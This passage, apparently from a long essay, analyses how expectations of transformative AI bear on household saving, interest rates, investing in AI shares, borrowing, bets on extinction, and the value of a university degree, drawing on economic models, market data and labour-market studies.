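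Each household therefore has a reason to save more than its neighbours. But in the model everyone starts with the same wealth and beliefs, so they all cut spending to save the same extra amount, and nobody's share changes. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all agreed to save less.

The race also drives up interest rates. In the model, owning capital such as machines and buildings earns a share of AI labour, but lending money does not. Lenders therefore demand a higher rate to make up for missing out on that share. Maresca calculated rates for two timelines, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and one on forecasts from Metaculus. Both assume that productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when transformative AI arrives.

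| Weight of wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

One-year rates rise from about 3% to between 10% and 16% when λ goes from 0 (wealth doesn't count) to 1. Raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only about one or two percentage points.

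The model's saving rates are much harder to believe. Households start by saving around 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme and attributes to the frictions and human limits that the model leaves out. Without the race, saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years, because households that expect to be much richer spend some of that wealth in advance. Both results come from the same growth forecasts, so the saving rate depends almost entirely on λ. Maresca assumes a value for λ and thinks it could plausibly be above 1. It would be 0 if a government shared out the income from AI equally.

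The model gives a single household a stronger reason to save if few others believe it, because the advantage of saving more cancels out only when every household does it. Maresca notes that most households probably don't share the model's timelines, and a household that saved more while its neighbours carried on as usual would increase its share. However, a high λ mainly helps people who are already rich. If every other household has average wealth, a household with half the average that increased its wealth by 10% would gain 5% of an average share if λ is 1, but only 3% if λ is 4.

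A common objection is that this saving isn't wasted, because it pays for data centres and power stations, which could bring transformative AI sooner or make the economy larger when it comes. Maresca's model can't fully include this benefit, because it fixes the chance of arrival in each year and the total amount of AI labour. Maresca acknowledges that private investment probably affects the pace of AI, and suggests extending the model so that investment expands AI labour. It's also unclear how much the boom will depend on ordinary savers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when saving from capital and AI labour income would be enough to finance further automation. Workers' savings would matter less under those conditions.

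The objection weakens the claim that the race makes society poorer, although anyone who fears transformative AI would see its earlier arrival as a further loss. The objection matters little for one household, whose savings are far too small to affect when transformative AI arrives or how large the economy is.

### Whether money keeps its value

These reasons to save more assume that the saver will still own something valuable after transformative AI arrives. That assumption could be wrong even if nobody dies. Humans might lose control of AI, a war might destroy property, or a government might redistribute wealth. The people who control the most powerful AI might also allocate goods according to loyalty, so savings would buy little.

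*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an economy in which AI systems accumulate capital of their own. If these systems respect human property rights, humans can keep accumulating capital too, but the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Human incomes could still rise, because a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy can be a growing amount. But human savers would depend on their property rights at a time when they produced little of what the economy needed.

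Savers may also struggle to keep their wealth through the transition. *Keeping capital is the challenge* agrees that capital will probably matter more after AGI, but argues that it will hold its value only if investors can still get reliable information. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) assumes that households cannot buy shares in privately held AI companies, so investing in listed ones would only partly protect them.

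People who expect money to become more important often cite L Rudolf L's essay, which argued that existing wealth would bring a lasting advantage. He has since added a note saying that many readers missed the point. By "capital" he also meant factories and data centres, and his main concern was that society would have less reason to care about humans once it no longer needed their work. This political concern also gives savers a reason to worry, because a state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to protect their savings.

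Even if savings survive, they may buy little extra happiness. Suppose one unit saved now becomes R units after arrival, while a person's spending rises from c₀ to c₁. With risk aversion γ, saving a little more is worth

R × (c₀/c₁)^γ

times as much as spending it now, before allowing for the chance that the savings are lost. If investments and living standards both rise tenfold, the result is 1 with log utility, so saving is as good as spending. With a risk aversion of 2, it is 0.1. If investments only double while living standards rise tenfold, the figures are 0.2 and 0.02.

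*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* relies on this effect when it advises readers to take a family trip to Italy now. If AI goes well, the money will add much less to their lives in 2040, and if it goes badly, they may be dead by then. The advice is sound when living standards rise much faster than savings. It is wrong for a person whose savings grow while their income disappears, because c₁ is smaller than c₀ and each unit saved will be worth more than it is today. Savings could also stay valuable in a very rich world if people still had to pay for treatments that greatly extend life.

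### Musk's advice and Schrager's reply

The best-known advice to stop saving comes from Elon Musk, who told the podcast *Moonshots* in January 2026, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." According to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and AI and robots to produce more than people can imagine wanting. Everyone would then have enough income for whatever they like, and better medical care than anyone can get today. In late October he called saving "pointless", though IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* (2026) points out that the claim depends on this abundance arriving.

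The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that he agreed with Musk but "would change the timeline", because Musk is normally early. The timeline matters a lot to savers, because if the abundance came in 2050, someone who retired in 2040 with no savings would have nothing saved to live on for ten years.

The economist Allison Schrager replied to Musk that January in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026). She describes herself as an AI optimist who has bet on the technology through an index fund. In the full column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, she considers several futures. In the first, AI resembles railways or electricity, which transformed life even though growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. Markets would rise, but probably not by enough to make up for how little Americans save, and retirees would still have to pay people to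 care for them.

In Schrager's second future, AI speeds up innovation and perhaps cures cancer. People would live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for, and carers' wages would probably rise because AI could not replace human company. In a third, AI disappoints, the data centres don't pay off and the stock market falls for years. Schrager accepts that nobody would need savings if AI killed everyone, but thinks people should not base their retirement plans on that possibility. She sees saving as a hedge against not knowing which future will come.

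Schrager is right that following Musk's advice requires great confidence. In the two-period model with no later income, a saver with log utility should cut saving from 50 to 5 only if they are about 95% sure that savings won't matter. A saver with a risk aversion of 2 would have to be 99.7% sure. Musk, the world's richest person, also loses nothing if he is wrong, unlike a listener who stops paying into a pension.

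Her argument is less useful for deciding how much to save, because a high chance of extinction is still a reason to save less. She also leaves out the future in which AI ends most wages and investors keep the gains, which is the strongest reason to save more. *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* (Varghese, 2026) comes closer to addressing that future by arguing that what happens to savers' pay and biggest bills matters more to them than cheaper services.

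### Cutting back and catching up

A saver who cuts contributions can raise them again if transformative AI doesn't arrive, but catching up is much harder late in a career. Suppose two people each save 10% of a constant salary at a 4% return, and both stop saving for seven years, until the end of 2033. If the first is 34 years from retirement when the pause begins, they must save 14.8% after it to reach their original target. If the second is 17 years from retirement, they must save 19.7%. In the example forecast, there is a 50% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2033 and they will have to catch up.

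Employer contributions can make saving worthwhile for someone who would otherwise stop. For the log saver with a state pension of 20 and a 20% chance that savings matter, the best contribution was zero. It would rise to 8 if an employer doubled every contribution.

Retirement savings do not have to be locked away until old age. A contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* argues that a Roth account, a US retirement account funded with taxed income, beats an ordinary taxable account even for someone certain that the world will end by 2030, because savers can withdraw their contributions at any time and pay no capital gains tax. The contributor makes an exception for workplace plans with a poor choice of investments. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* adds that US means tests generally ignore retirement accounts, and that creditors who win a lawsuit against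 a saver cannot take money from a 401(k), a common workplace plan.

Accessible savings are also useful long before retirement. In the comments on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, the person who gave the advice about Italy says it was never meant as a general case for spending, because saving often gives people more flexibility in the near term. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55% of American adults had set aside three months' expenses for an emergency. The rest have good reason to build up that reserve whatever they think about 2050, since they may need it if they lose their jobs next year.

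## What to invest in and whether to borrow

An emergency reserve belongs in cash. People usually choose investments for the rest of their savings by comparing average return and risk. Someone who takes transformative AI seriously should also consider which outcomes each investment pays off in, because extra money is worth most in the outcomes where the person has least. An investment with a lower average return can be the better choice if it pays off in those outcomes.

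Suppose a translator, a dentist and an AI engineer each have 20 to invest and would earn 50 in an ordinary future. There is a 10% chance of an "AI future", in which the translator's income falls to 10, the dentist's stays at 50 and the engineer's rises to 100. A safe investment is worth 20 in both futures. AI shares are worth 15 in the ordinary future and 60 in the AI future, or 19.5 on average. The table gives the guaranteed amount of spending that would bring each person the same expected satisfaction as their uncertain income and investment combined, assuming log utility.

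| Person | All in the safe investment | All in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 64.3 | 65.5 |
| Dentist | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| AI engineer | 73.9 | 71.1 |

The translator does best with about 14.5 in AI shares and 5.5 in the safe investment, despite the lower average return. The other two should avoid the shares, which would pay most when they need the money least. Staff at AI companies who are partly paid in shares resemble the engineer, so they have more reason than most people to sell them.

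### What the insurance costs and where it fails

Other investors also see this advantage and bid up the price. *Hedging the Singularity*, which AI agents wrote to a specification by Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board, models the effect. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by 20%. If such an advance has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If one in five such advances would also kill everyone, AI shares trade at only 20.5 times their dividends, because in those cases investors wouldn't be alive to use the higher payouts.

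At these prices, AI shares suit people who stand to lose more from AI than the typical investor does, and are too expensive for people who stand to lose less. A broad index fund, which holds AI companies in proportion to their market value, is therefore a sensible default. The translator has a reason to put a larger fraction of their money into AI than the index does, and the engineer a smaller one.

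The insurance can fail in several ways. AI shares can crash without any transformation, and a crash may come in the same recession that costs the owner a job. The gains may go to privately held companies or to companies that do not exist yet. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) adds that a rival may overtake the company an investor chose, or a government may nationalise the chosen company's profits.

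Suppose that in the AI future, AI shares bought as insurance either return 60 or become worthless. The translator should buy some only if the chance that they pay is above about 65%. Owning many AI companies, along with chipmakers and power suppliers, reduces the risk of picking the wrong company but not the risks from private ownership or taxes.

Taxes may do less harm than the other failures, because the money can come back to the worker. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that a few people own most capital and ownership of AI services is even more concentrated, which would give most voters a reason to tax capital. In the most extreme example in *Hedging the Singularity*, output grows tenfold while the typical household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the winners, with about a quarter of the proceeds wasted, would raise that household's consumption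 to 3.5 times its original level, so losing its AI shares would matter little. A translator in Portugal who owns American shares is in a worse position, since the United States could tax the profits and share the money only among its own residents.

### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

Bonds are the usual alternative to shares, and their prices may also reflect expectations about AI. In a January 2023 forum post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people have little reason to save if they expect to be either much richer or dead soon. If either belief is widespread, people should lend less, which should push up long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation).

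Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), gives a standard equation for this relationship. With γ for risk aversion, as before, it is

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v.

Here r is the real interest rate and ρ is the discount rate, which includes the annual chance of death, so an extra 2% chance of extinction each year adds about 2 points to r. The expected growth rate of consumption, g, affects r more when γ is high, because extra money then loses its value faster as people get richer. The last term is subtracted because when growth is more uncertain, meaning its variance v is larger, people save more in case the future turns out badly, which lowers r.

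If we ignore uncertainty and set ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the real interest rate is 3% when growth is 2% and 31% when growth is 30%. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues examined. At the end of 2022, ten-year and thirty-year US real rates were both 1.6%, and the post concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of advanced AI within ten years.

Real rates are now much higher. The yields on inflation-linked US government bonds (TIPS) are real rates, because the bonds' payments rise with consumer prices. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), compared with a long-term average of 0.99% (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026). In August, the US Treasury sold thirty-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years (Enna, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield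 of 2.973%*, 2026).

These yields are still far below what short timelines would imply under the equation. If half of all arrivals in the example forecast meant extinction, that risk alone would add about 3 percentage points to a ten-year yield. Together with the 3% that goes with ordinary growth, the yield would be about 6%, twice the actual figure.

AI may also explain little of the recent rise in bond yields. Strategists at the bank ING, quoted in The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and more to inflation and government deficits. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) finds that the rise in ten-year yields since February was mostly in real rates, which is hard to reconcile with a large role for inflation. Heavy borrowing may be a better explanation. Robertson's *AI-driven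 surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) links higher real rates to bond sales by governments and AI companies. Companies that borrow to build data centres can push up rates even if no lender expects transformative AI.

Bond yields reacted differently to two recent scares about AI. In mid-October, yields fell sharply despite two reports of unexpectedly high inflation. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to worries about AI. Three weeks later, AI shares fell heavily as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres, but long-term yields barely moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, takes this as evidence that deficits, not AI, are keeping yields high. Each case covers only a few days, so neither is strong evidence.

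### What bonds do when a new model comes out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) is a larger test, covering 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured how US government bond yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and also used a window of 30 days on each side. To see whether the changes could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the actual releases.

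Yields fell around the releases, although the equation seems to predict a rise. At some maturities they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and the fall lasted about six weeks. With the shorter window, a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the many bonds tested. With the longer window, it would occur by chance 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

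The researchers then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, where the chance figures were 0.7% and 4% for the two windows. They did not change significantly around the second group. The pattern held when any one release was removed, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant.

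This is good evidence that bond investors respond to news about AI, but it doesn't show what they expect. In the simplest model, the average release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of risk. It is hard to believe that investors came to expect so much less growth, or so much lower a chance of an extreme outcome, over three years in which AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also consider other explanations, such as AI increasing the wealth of rich people, who then save more, or AI making US government debt safer by raising future tax revenue.

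The study also measures how yields changed around model releases, not their overall level. The investment manager PIMCO found that a forward-looking real rate rose by about 1 percentage point overall from January 2023, even though it fell by about 1 point over the 43 days when important models came out. Something else must have pushed it up by about 2 points on the other days.

### Two models, two opposite rates

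Maresca offers another explanation, the race for wealth described in the previous section, which raises one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. A second paper by Maresca finds that the risk-free rate instead falls to near zero, even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the same paper, the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

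The two models differ in which assets people can own. In the first, every household can own the capital that brings a share of AI labour. In the second, some people live on wages and cannot buy risky assets, so they can save only by lending. When they expect AI to take their wages, they lend as much as they can, which drives the interest rate down. Maresca, quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, says the papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

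Households do not yet seem to be behaving like those in the second model. The Minneapolis Fed (2026) found no evidence of precautionary saving in the United States, where the saving rate is near a historic low. Workers in the model do badly partly because they can't buy shares, but real workers can put at least some of their savings into an index fund.

The models also show how risky long-term bonds can be. A thirty-year inflation-linked bond that yields 3% and makes a single payment at maturity would lose 58% of its price if yields rose to 6%, and gain 143% if they fell to zero. Someone who may have to sell early is betting on which model is right. A person who needs the money in 2036 can avoid that risk by buying a bond that matures that year and holding it until then.

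### Whether to trust the market

Chow and colleagues argued that either markets are right, in which case transformative AI is probably far off and people should move their timelines later, or markets are wrong, and people with short timelines can profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that real rates will rise. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* took the first view, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years.

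The argument for moving one's timeline has weakened since then. If expecting transformative AI can push rates towards 16% or towards zero, we can infer little from a yield of 2.9% about how soon investors expect it. Earlier, Chow and colleagues themselves noted that rates need not rise if AI brings new goods that keep extra money valuable, and Decker's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* made a similar point about better goods. If a pound will buy a much better television in ten years, people have a reason to save more.

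Markets also price extinction poorly. A trader who correctly bets on it cannot collect afterwards, so they profit only if other traders become frightened first. Traders have a better reason to bet on growth, but they can still lose money for years while they wait for others to agree.

Anyone who borrowed at a long fixed rate after reading the 2023 post has done well, because rates have since risen. But deficits, rather than expectations of transformative AI, may have caused most of the increase, so the rise is weak evidence for short timelines.

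It still makes sense for a household to hold an index fund by default, since it has no special knowledge of which AI company will win. Its knowledge of how much of its own income AI threatens is a better reason to depart from the index.

### Borrowing and being wrong about the date

Borrowing is risky even if transformative AI arrives soon, because wages could disappear while property rights survive. Lenders would then still expect repayment when borrowers had the least money. Short timelines seem to favour borrowing if we consider only extinction, after which no one would repay loans, and shared abundance, in which repayment would be easy.

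A borrower can also be wrong about the date. For example, a man who takes home 60,000 a year feels sure that debts will not matter after 2028. At the end of 2026, he borrows 100,000 for 15 years at a fixed rate 5 points above inflation, and spends an extra 50,000 in each of the next two years. He must repay about 9,600 a year in today's money.

If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he still owes about 90,500. He must live on 50,400 a year until the end of 2041, or until AI makes the debt irrelevant. If that happens at the end of 2036, he will already have repaid about 96,000, nearly as much as he borrowed.

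With log utility, the two years of high spending make up for just under six years of repayments after 2028. He therefore comes out ahead if the debt stops mattering by late 2034. Under the example forecast, this has a 52% chance if transformative AI always cancels the debt when it arrives. Borrowing is still a mistake on average, because he should expect about 6.5 years of repayments after 2028. He would probably gain by borrowing, but his loss if he were wrong would be larger.

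On the "fast" view from the first section, the expected number falls to 2.4 years, and the loan looks attractive. This assumes that AI's arrival cancels the debt. If, in more than about 9% of the cases where AI arrives, he instead loses his wages, still owes the debt and receives 20,000 a year in public support, he should not borrow even on the fast view. Bankruptcy could limit the damage, but it might also take the savings he would then need.

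Keeping cheap debt is easier to justify than taking on new debt. A homeowner with a fixed-rate mortgage at 3% gains little by repaying it early when ten-year government bonds yield 5.07%, although tax on the bond interest narrows the gap. Not repaying early also keeps the money available if the homeowner loses a job. If interest rates rise further, the old mortgage becomes a better deal, and if they fall, many American borrowers can refinance.

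Borrowing to buy AI shares is riskier than doing either alone. If transformative AI doesn't arrive and the shares crash, the investor loses the money and still has to repay the loan out of wages. A loan secured on the shares can be worse, because the lender may force a sale when the price is lowest.

### Bets on doom

Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect if they win, so the sceptic has to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

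This bet works like a 13-year loan from Caplan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% above inflation. If Caplan could otherwise have earned 2% above inflation, he profits on average as long as the chance of doom is below 35% and Yudkowsky can be relied on to repay. A bank loan at the same rate would have the same advantage for Yudkowsky, since the bank could not collect after doom either. But most banks require monthly payments.

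Two people who disagree about the risk of extinction can usually find a bet that both expect to profit from. Suppose one sees a 25% chance of extinction by the end of 2033, the other sees 2%, and each can earn 2.9% a year above inflation elsewhere. The sceptic pays the other person $100 now. Any inflation-adjusted repayment between about $125 and $163 at the end of 2033 gives both an expected profit by their own estimates. The sceptic has to wait seven years for money from someone who has planned not to need it, so such bets can only be as large as the sceptic's trust allows. The more worried person also benefits from the early payment only if they spend it before extinction.

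### Getting at the money early

Similar reasoning makes accessible savings attractive to people with short timelines. Savers can withdraw their contributions to an American Roth account at any time. Traditional workplace accounts look worse because savers pay income tax on withdrawals and, before age 59½, usually a 10% penalty.

The 10% penalty for early withdrawal matters less when AI threatens someone's wages, because losing a job can also lower her tax rate. Suppose a worker pays 22% tax on the last part of her income. She can put $1,000 into a traditional retirement account before tax, or pay the tax and invest $780 elsewhere. If she withdraws the money soon while her tax rate is still 22%, she keeps $680 after tax and the penalty, 13% less than if she had invested outside the account. But if she has lost her job and pays only 10% tax, she keeps $800, so the account leaves her with $20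 more when she needs the money most.

Some pensions do not allow early withdrawal, even with a penalty. In the United Kingdom, most people cannot draw on a private pension before 55, and the minimum age rises to 57 in April 2028. A 40-year-old there who fears losing work by 2033 should keep enough outside the pension to live on while looking for another job, even if that means less tax relief.

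## Education and choice of occupation

Economists call skills and credentials human capital because people invest in them for a later return. The main cost of a degree is usually the pay that a student forgoes. The return is the graduate premium, the percentage by which a degree raises a graduate's earnings. Most of the costs come at the start and the returns are spread over decades, so the early arrival of transformative AI threatens a degree more than it threatens most investments. Unlike shares, a half-finished degree also cannot be sold if the student regrets starting it.

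### What a four-year degree has to pay

A student who starts a degree in mid-2027 and graduates in mid-2031 gives up four years of pay. In an ordinary future, the student then works for 40 years and earns a premium over what they would have made without the degree. If we leave out tuition for now and count a year's pay in 2060 the same as a year's pay today, the degree breaks even at a premium of 4/40, or 10%.

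Now suppose that arrival ends all pay, for graduates and everyone else. Weighting each year by the example forecast's survival probability gives these totals:

| Period | Student is | Years | Average survival probability | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 to end-2028 | Studying | 1.5 | 87.5% | 1.3 |
| End-2028 to mid-2031 | Studying | 2.5 | 72.5% | 1.8 |
| Mid-2031 to end-2033 | Working | 2.5 | 57.5% | 1.4 |
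| End-2033 to end-2050 | Working | 17 | 35% | 6.0 |
| End-2050 to mid-2071 | Working | 20.5 | 20% | 4.1 |

The expected forgone pay falls from 4 years to about 3.1, and the expected years of earning the premium fall from 40 to about 11.5. The break-even premium therefore rises to 3.1/11.5, or about 27%. People who carry the gene for Huntington disease face much the same calculation, because the illness usually shortens their working lives.

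Most of the degree's expected benefit, about 8 of the 11.5 premium years, comes from the 20% chance that AI doesn't arrive within the plan. The degree is also insurance, so a student who dreads reaching 50 without qualifications when employers still require them can reasonably accept a premium somewhat below the break-even.

Shorter courses have to pay much less. In the next table, every course starts in mid-2027 and every career ends in mid-2071.

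| Full-time study needed | Break-even premium in an ordinary future | Break-even premium on the example forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 7% |
| 2 years | 5% | 13% |
| 4 years | 10% | 27% |
| 8 years | 22% | 57% |

The table also applies to students partway through a degree, if the premium comes only with the diploma. A student with one year left needs a premium of only 7% to justify finishing, because they can't get the earlier years back either way.

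### Changing the assumptions

The 27% depends on several simplifications. This table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even premium |
|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 27% |
| Tuition costs a quarter as much as the forgone pay | 34% |
| Future pay counts for 3% less with each year of delay | 44% |
| "Fast" view from the first section | 62% |
| "Slow" view from the first section | 20% |
| Graduates keep their jobs for two years after arrival, others lose theirs at once | 18% |
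| Others keep their jobs for two years after arrival, graduates lose theirs at once | 35% |
| Each year at university is worth half a year's pay in itself | 14% |

Transformative AI may also end the extra pay that a degree brings without ending ordinary pay. In that case, the break-even stays at 27% if the student drops out when the AI arrives and takes an ordinary job, and rises to 35% if they finish the degree anyway.

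The break-even varies between 18% and 35% depending on whether a degree helps during the transition. Some evidence suggests that it does. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data to early 2026, examines the quarter of US occupations whose exposure to AI grew most. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 in these occupations fell by about 9% on average, while the number of young workers without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15%. But these occupations don't include plumbing, for example, so the comparison doesn't show whether a 19-year-old should choose a degree or a trade.

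When people plan around transformative AI, they usually give too little weight to the value of university in itself. Students get this value while they study, so they will already have had it if transformative AI arrives in 2035. For someone who expects a catastrophe and enjoys studying, it may be the best reason to enrol.

A degree also keeps other paths open. Graduate schools, many professions and some countries' visa rules require one, and a person who has no use for it at 22 may need it at 30. These options are worth most to students who don't yet know what they want to do. Degrees taken to influence AI policy have to be judged differently, since their main return isn't a salary.

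### First jobs in exposed occupations

Transformative AI probably won't end all pay on a single day, although the calculation assumes it will. So far, the clearest change has been in the hiring of beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

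Firms produced this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing workers. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them rather than help with them. They also appear in work that relies on codified knowledge, the kind that can be learned from textbooks. This should worry students, because much of a degree consists of such knowledge.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

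Danish data also cast doubt on the idea that chatbots are directly replacing junior workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official employment records up to December 2024. They found the same decline in early-career employment, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use accounted for none of it. Employment at those workplaces, including that of young workers, changed no differently from employment elsewhere, whereas direct replacement should have caused the largest cuts there.

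AI could still have contributed, because firms that have not adopted it may be delaying hiring in anticipation of AI or losing business to rivals that use it. In contrast to the Danish findings, *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites a study in which US firms that adopted AI reduced early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. That study identified adopters from their job advertisements, whereas the Danish researchers asked workers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

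In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025. *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers who examined complete employment records up to March 2025 found only a slight decline for young workers in exposed jobs, too small to distinguish from chance. But both Nordic datasets end before AI agents came into wide use. The American gap, measured the same way, grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

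If a graduate takes a year to find a first job, and someone without the degree would have had work throughout, the break-even premium rises from 27% to 34%. The degree can still be worthwhile, but the risk of slower hiring is a reason to seek work experience during the course, especially in subjects whose graduates go into exposed occupations.

### What students are doing

Many students have already reacted to AI, mostly by changing what they study. In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 American students working towards an associate or bachelor's degree. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 16% had changed their field of study because of AI. Among bachelor's students, 13% had changed and 42% had given at least a fair amount of thought to switching. According to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors*, about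 a quarter of students in technology and vocational fields had changed.

The participants were all enrolled students from an opt-in online panel, so the survey excludes anyone who had left or never applied. It also relies on students' own explanations of why they switched. Some enrolled partly because of AI, though, as 12% said concern about its effect on the job market was an important reason.

Enrolment records show a similar pattern without relying on what students say. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) compares this autumn's American enrolment with last autumn's:

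| Group | Change from autumn 2025 |
|---|---|
| All students | +0.2% |
| Community college undergraduates | +1.2% |
| Master's students | −3.7% |
| Computing, four-year colleges | −12.4% |
| Computing, two-year colleges | −12.3% |
| Health subjects, four-year colleges | +6.2% |
| Health subjects, two-year colleges | +4.3% |

These figures show little sign that fear of AI is keeping many people out of university. The decline in master's enrolment fits the idea that short timelines make extra years of study less attractive. However, The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions affordability and new limits on federal loans for graduate students, either of which could lower enrolment on its own.

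There is stronger evidence that AI affects which subjects students choose. Goldman Sachs rated more than 180 subjects by how easily AI could automate the jobs their recent graduates held. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that computer science, statistics, and management and quantitative methods had the highest risk, while pharmacy, nursing and education were among the safest. Students began moving from riskier subjects to safer ones only in the 2024–25 academic year or later. By 2025–26, enrolment in computer science was down by more than 10%, while enrolment in healthcare and engineering was up by about 3% on average.

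Following the crowd also carries a risk, because students choosing a subject today will look for work around 2031 alongside everyone else who made the same choice. A 12% fall in computing enrolment means fewer new programmers will compete for jobs then, which partly offsets weaker hiring. Nursing courses have limited places, which limits competition for those who get in but prevents many others from switching.

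### Leaving, switching, shortening or staying

A few students have gone further and left college. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, citing an interview with Forbes, reports that Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and later dropped out because she feared that AGI would cause human extinction, perhaps before she could graduate. According to *When Fear Shapes Life Decisions* (2025), a blog post about the interviews, Nikola Jurković, who wrote the guide to three-year timelines, told Forbes that if automation is about to end someone's career, each year in college shortens it by a year. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely.

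Jurković is right about anyone whose career will end soon. If all jobs were certain to disappear at the end of 2030, a student with one year left in mid-2027 would work for only two and a half years after graduating, and would need a 40% premium to justify finishing. A first-year student would get nothing from the degree. But under the example forecast, the chance that transformative AI arrives by then is only 32%, so the student with one year left needs a premium of just 7%. Most of his disagreement with Marcus is about the forecast, and few students can be confident enough of an early date to act as if it were certain.

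Blair's reason is extinction. If it is coming, her choice depends on how she would spend the time before it. Leaving makes sense for someone who would rather be elsewhere or who can do something useful about the risk, but little sense for someone who would spend the same years in a dull job.

In *How do I plan my life* (Kuperman, 2025), Oliver Kuperman, an undergraduate due to graduate in 2028, asked other forum members whether he should drop out. He worried that AI already coded better than he did and that too many graduates would be competing for too few jobs. One commenter strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out without an excellent alternative. The commenter thought a degree could become more valuable as a signal, because employers will find it harder to compare applicants using work tests once AI can help everyone do well on them.

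Universities have the same problem with their own tests. An MIT committee concluded that AI can complete almost all of its undergraduates' written assignments (reported in Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete 'almost' all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). If grades stop showing what a student can do, the degree becomes a weaker signal too. Degrees that rely on supervised exams, laboratory work or clinical placements are less affected, and applicants can check how a degree is assessed before enrolling.

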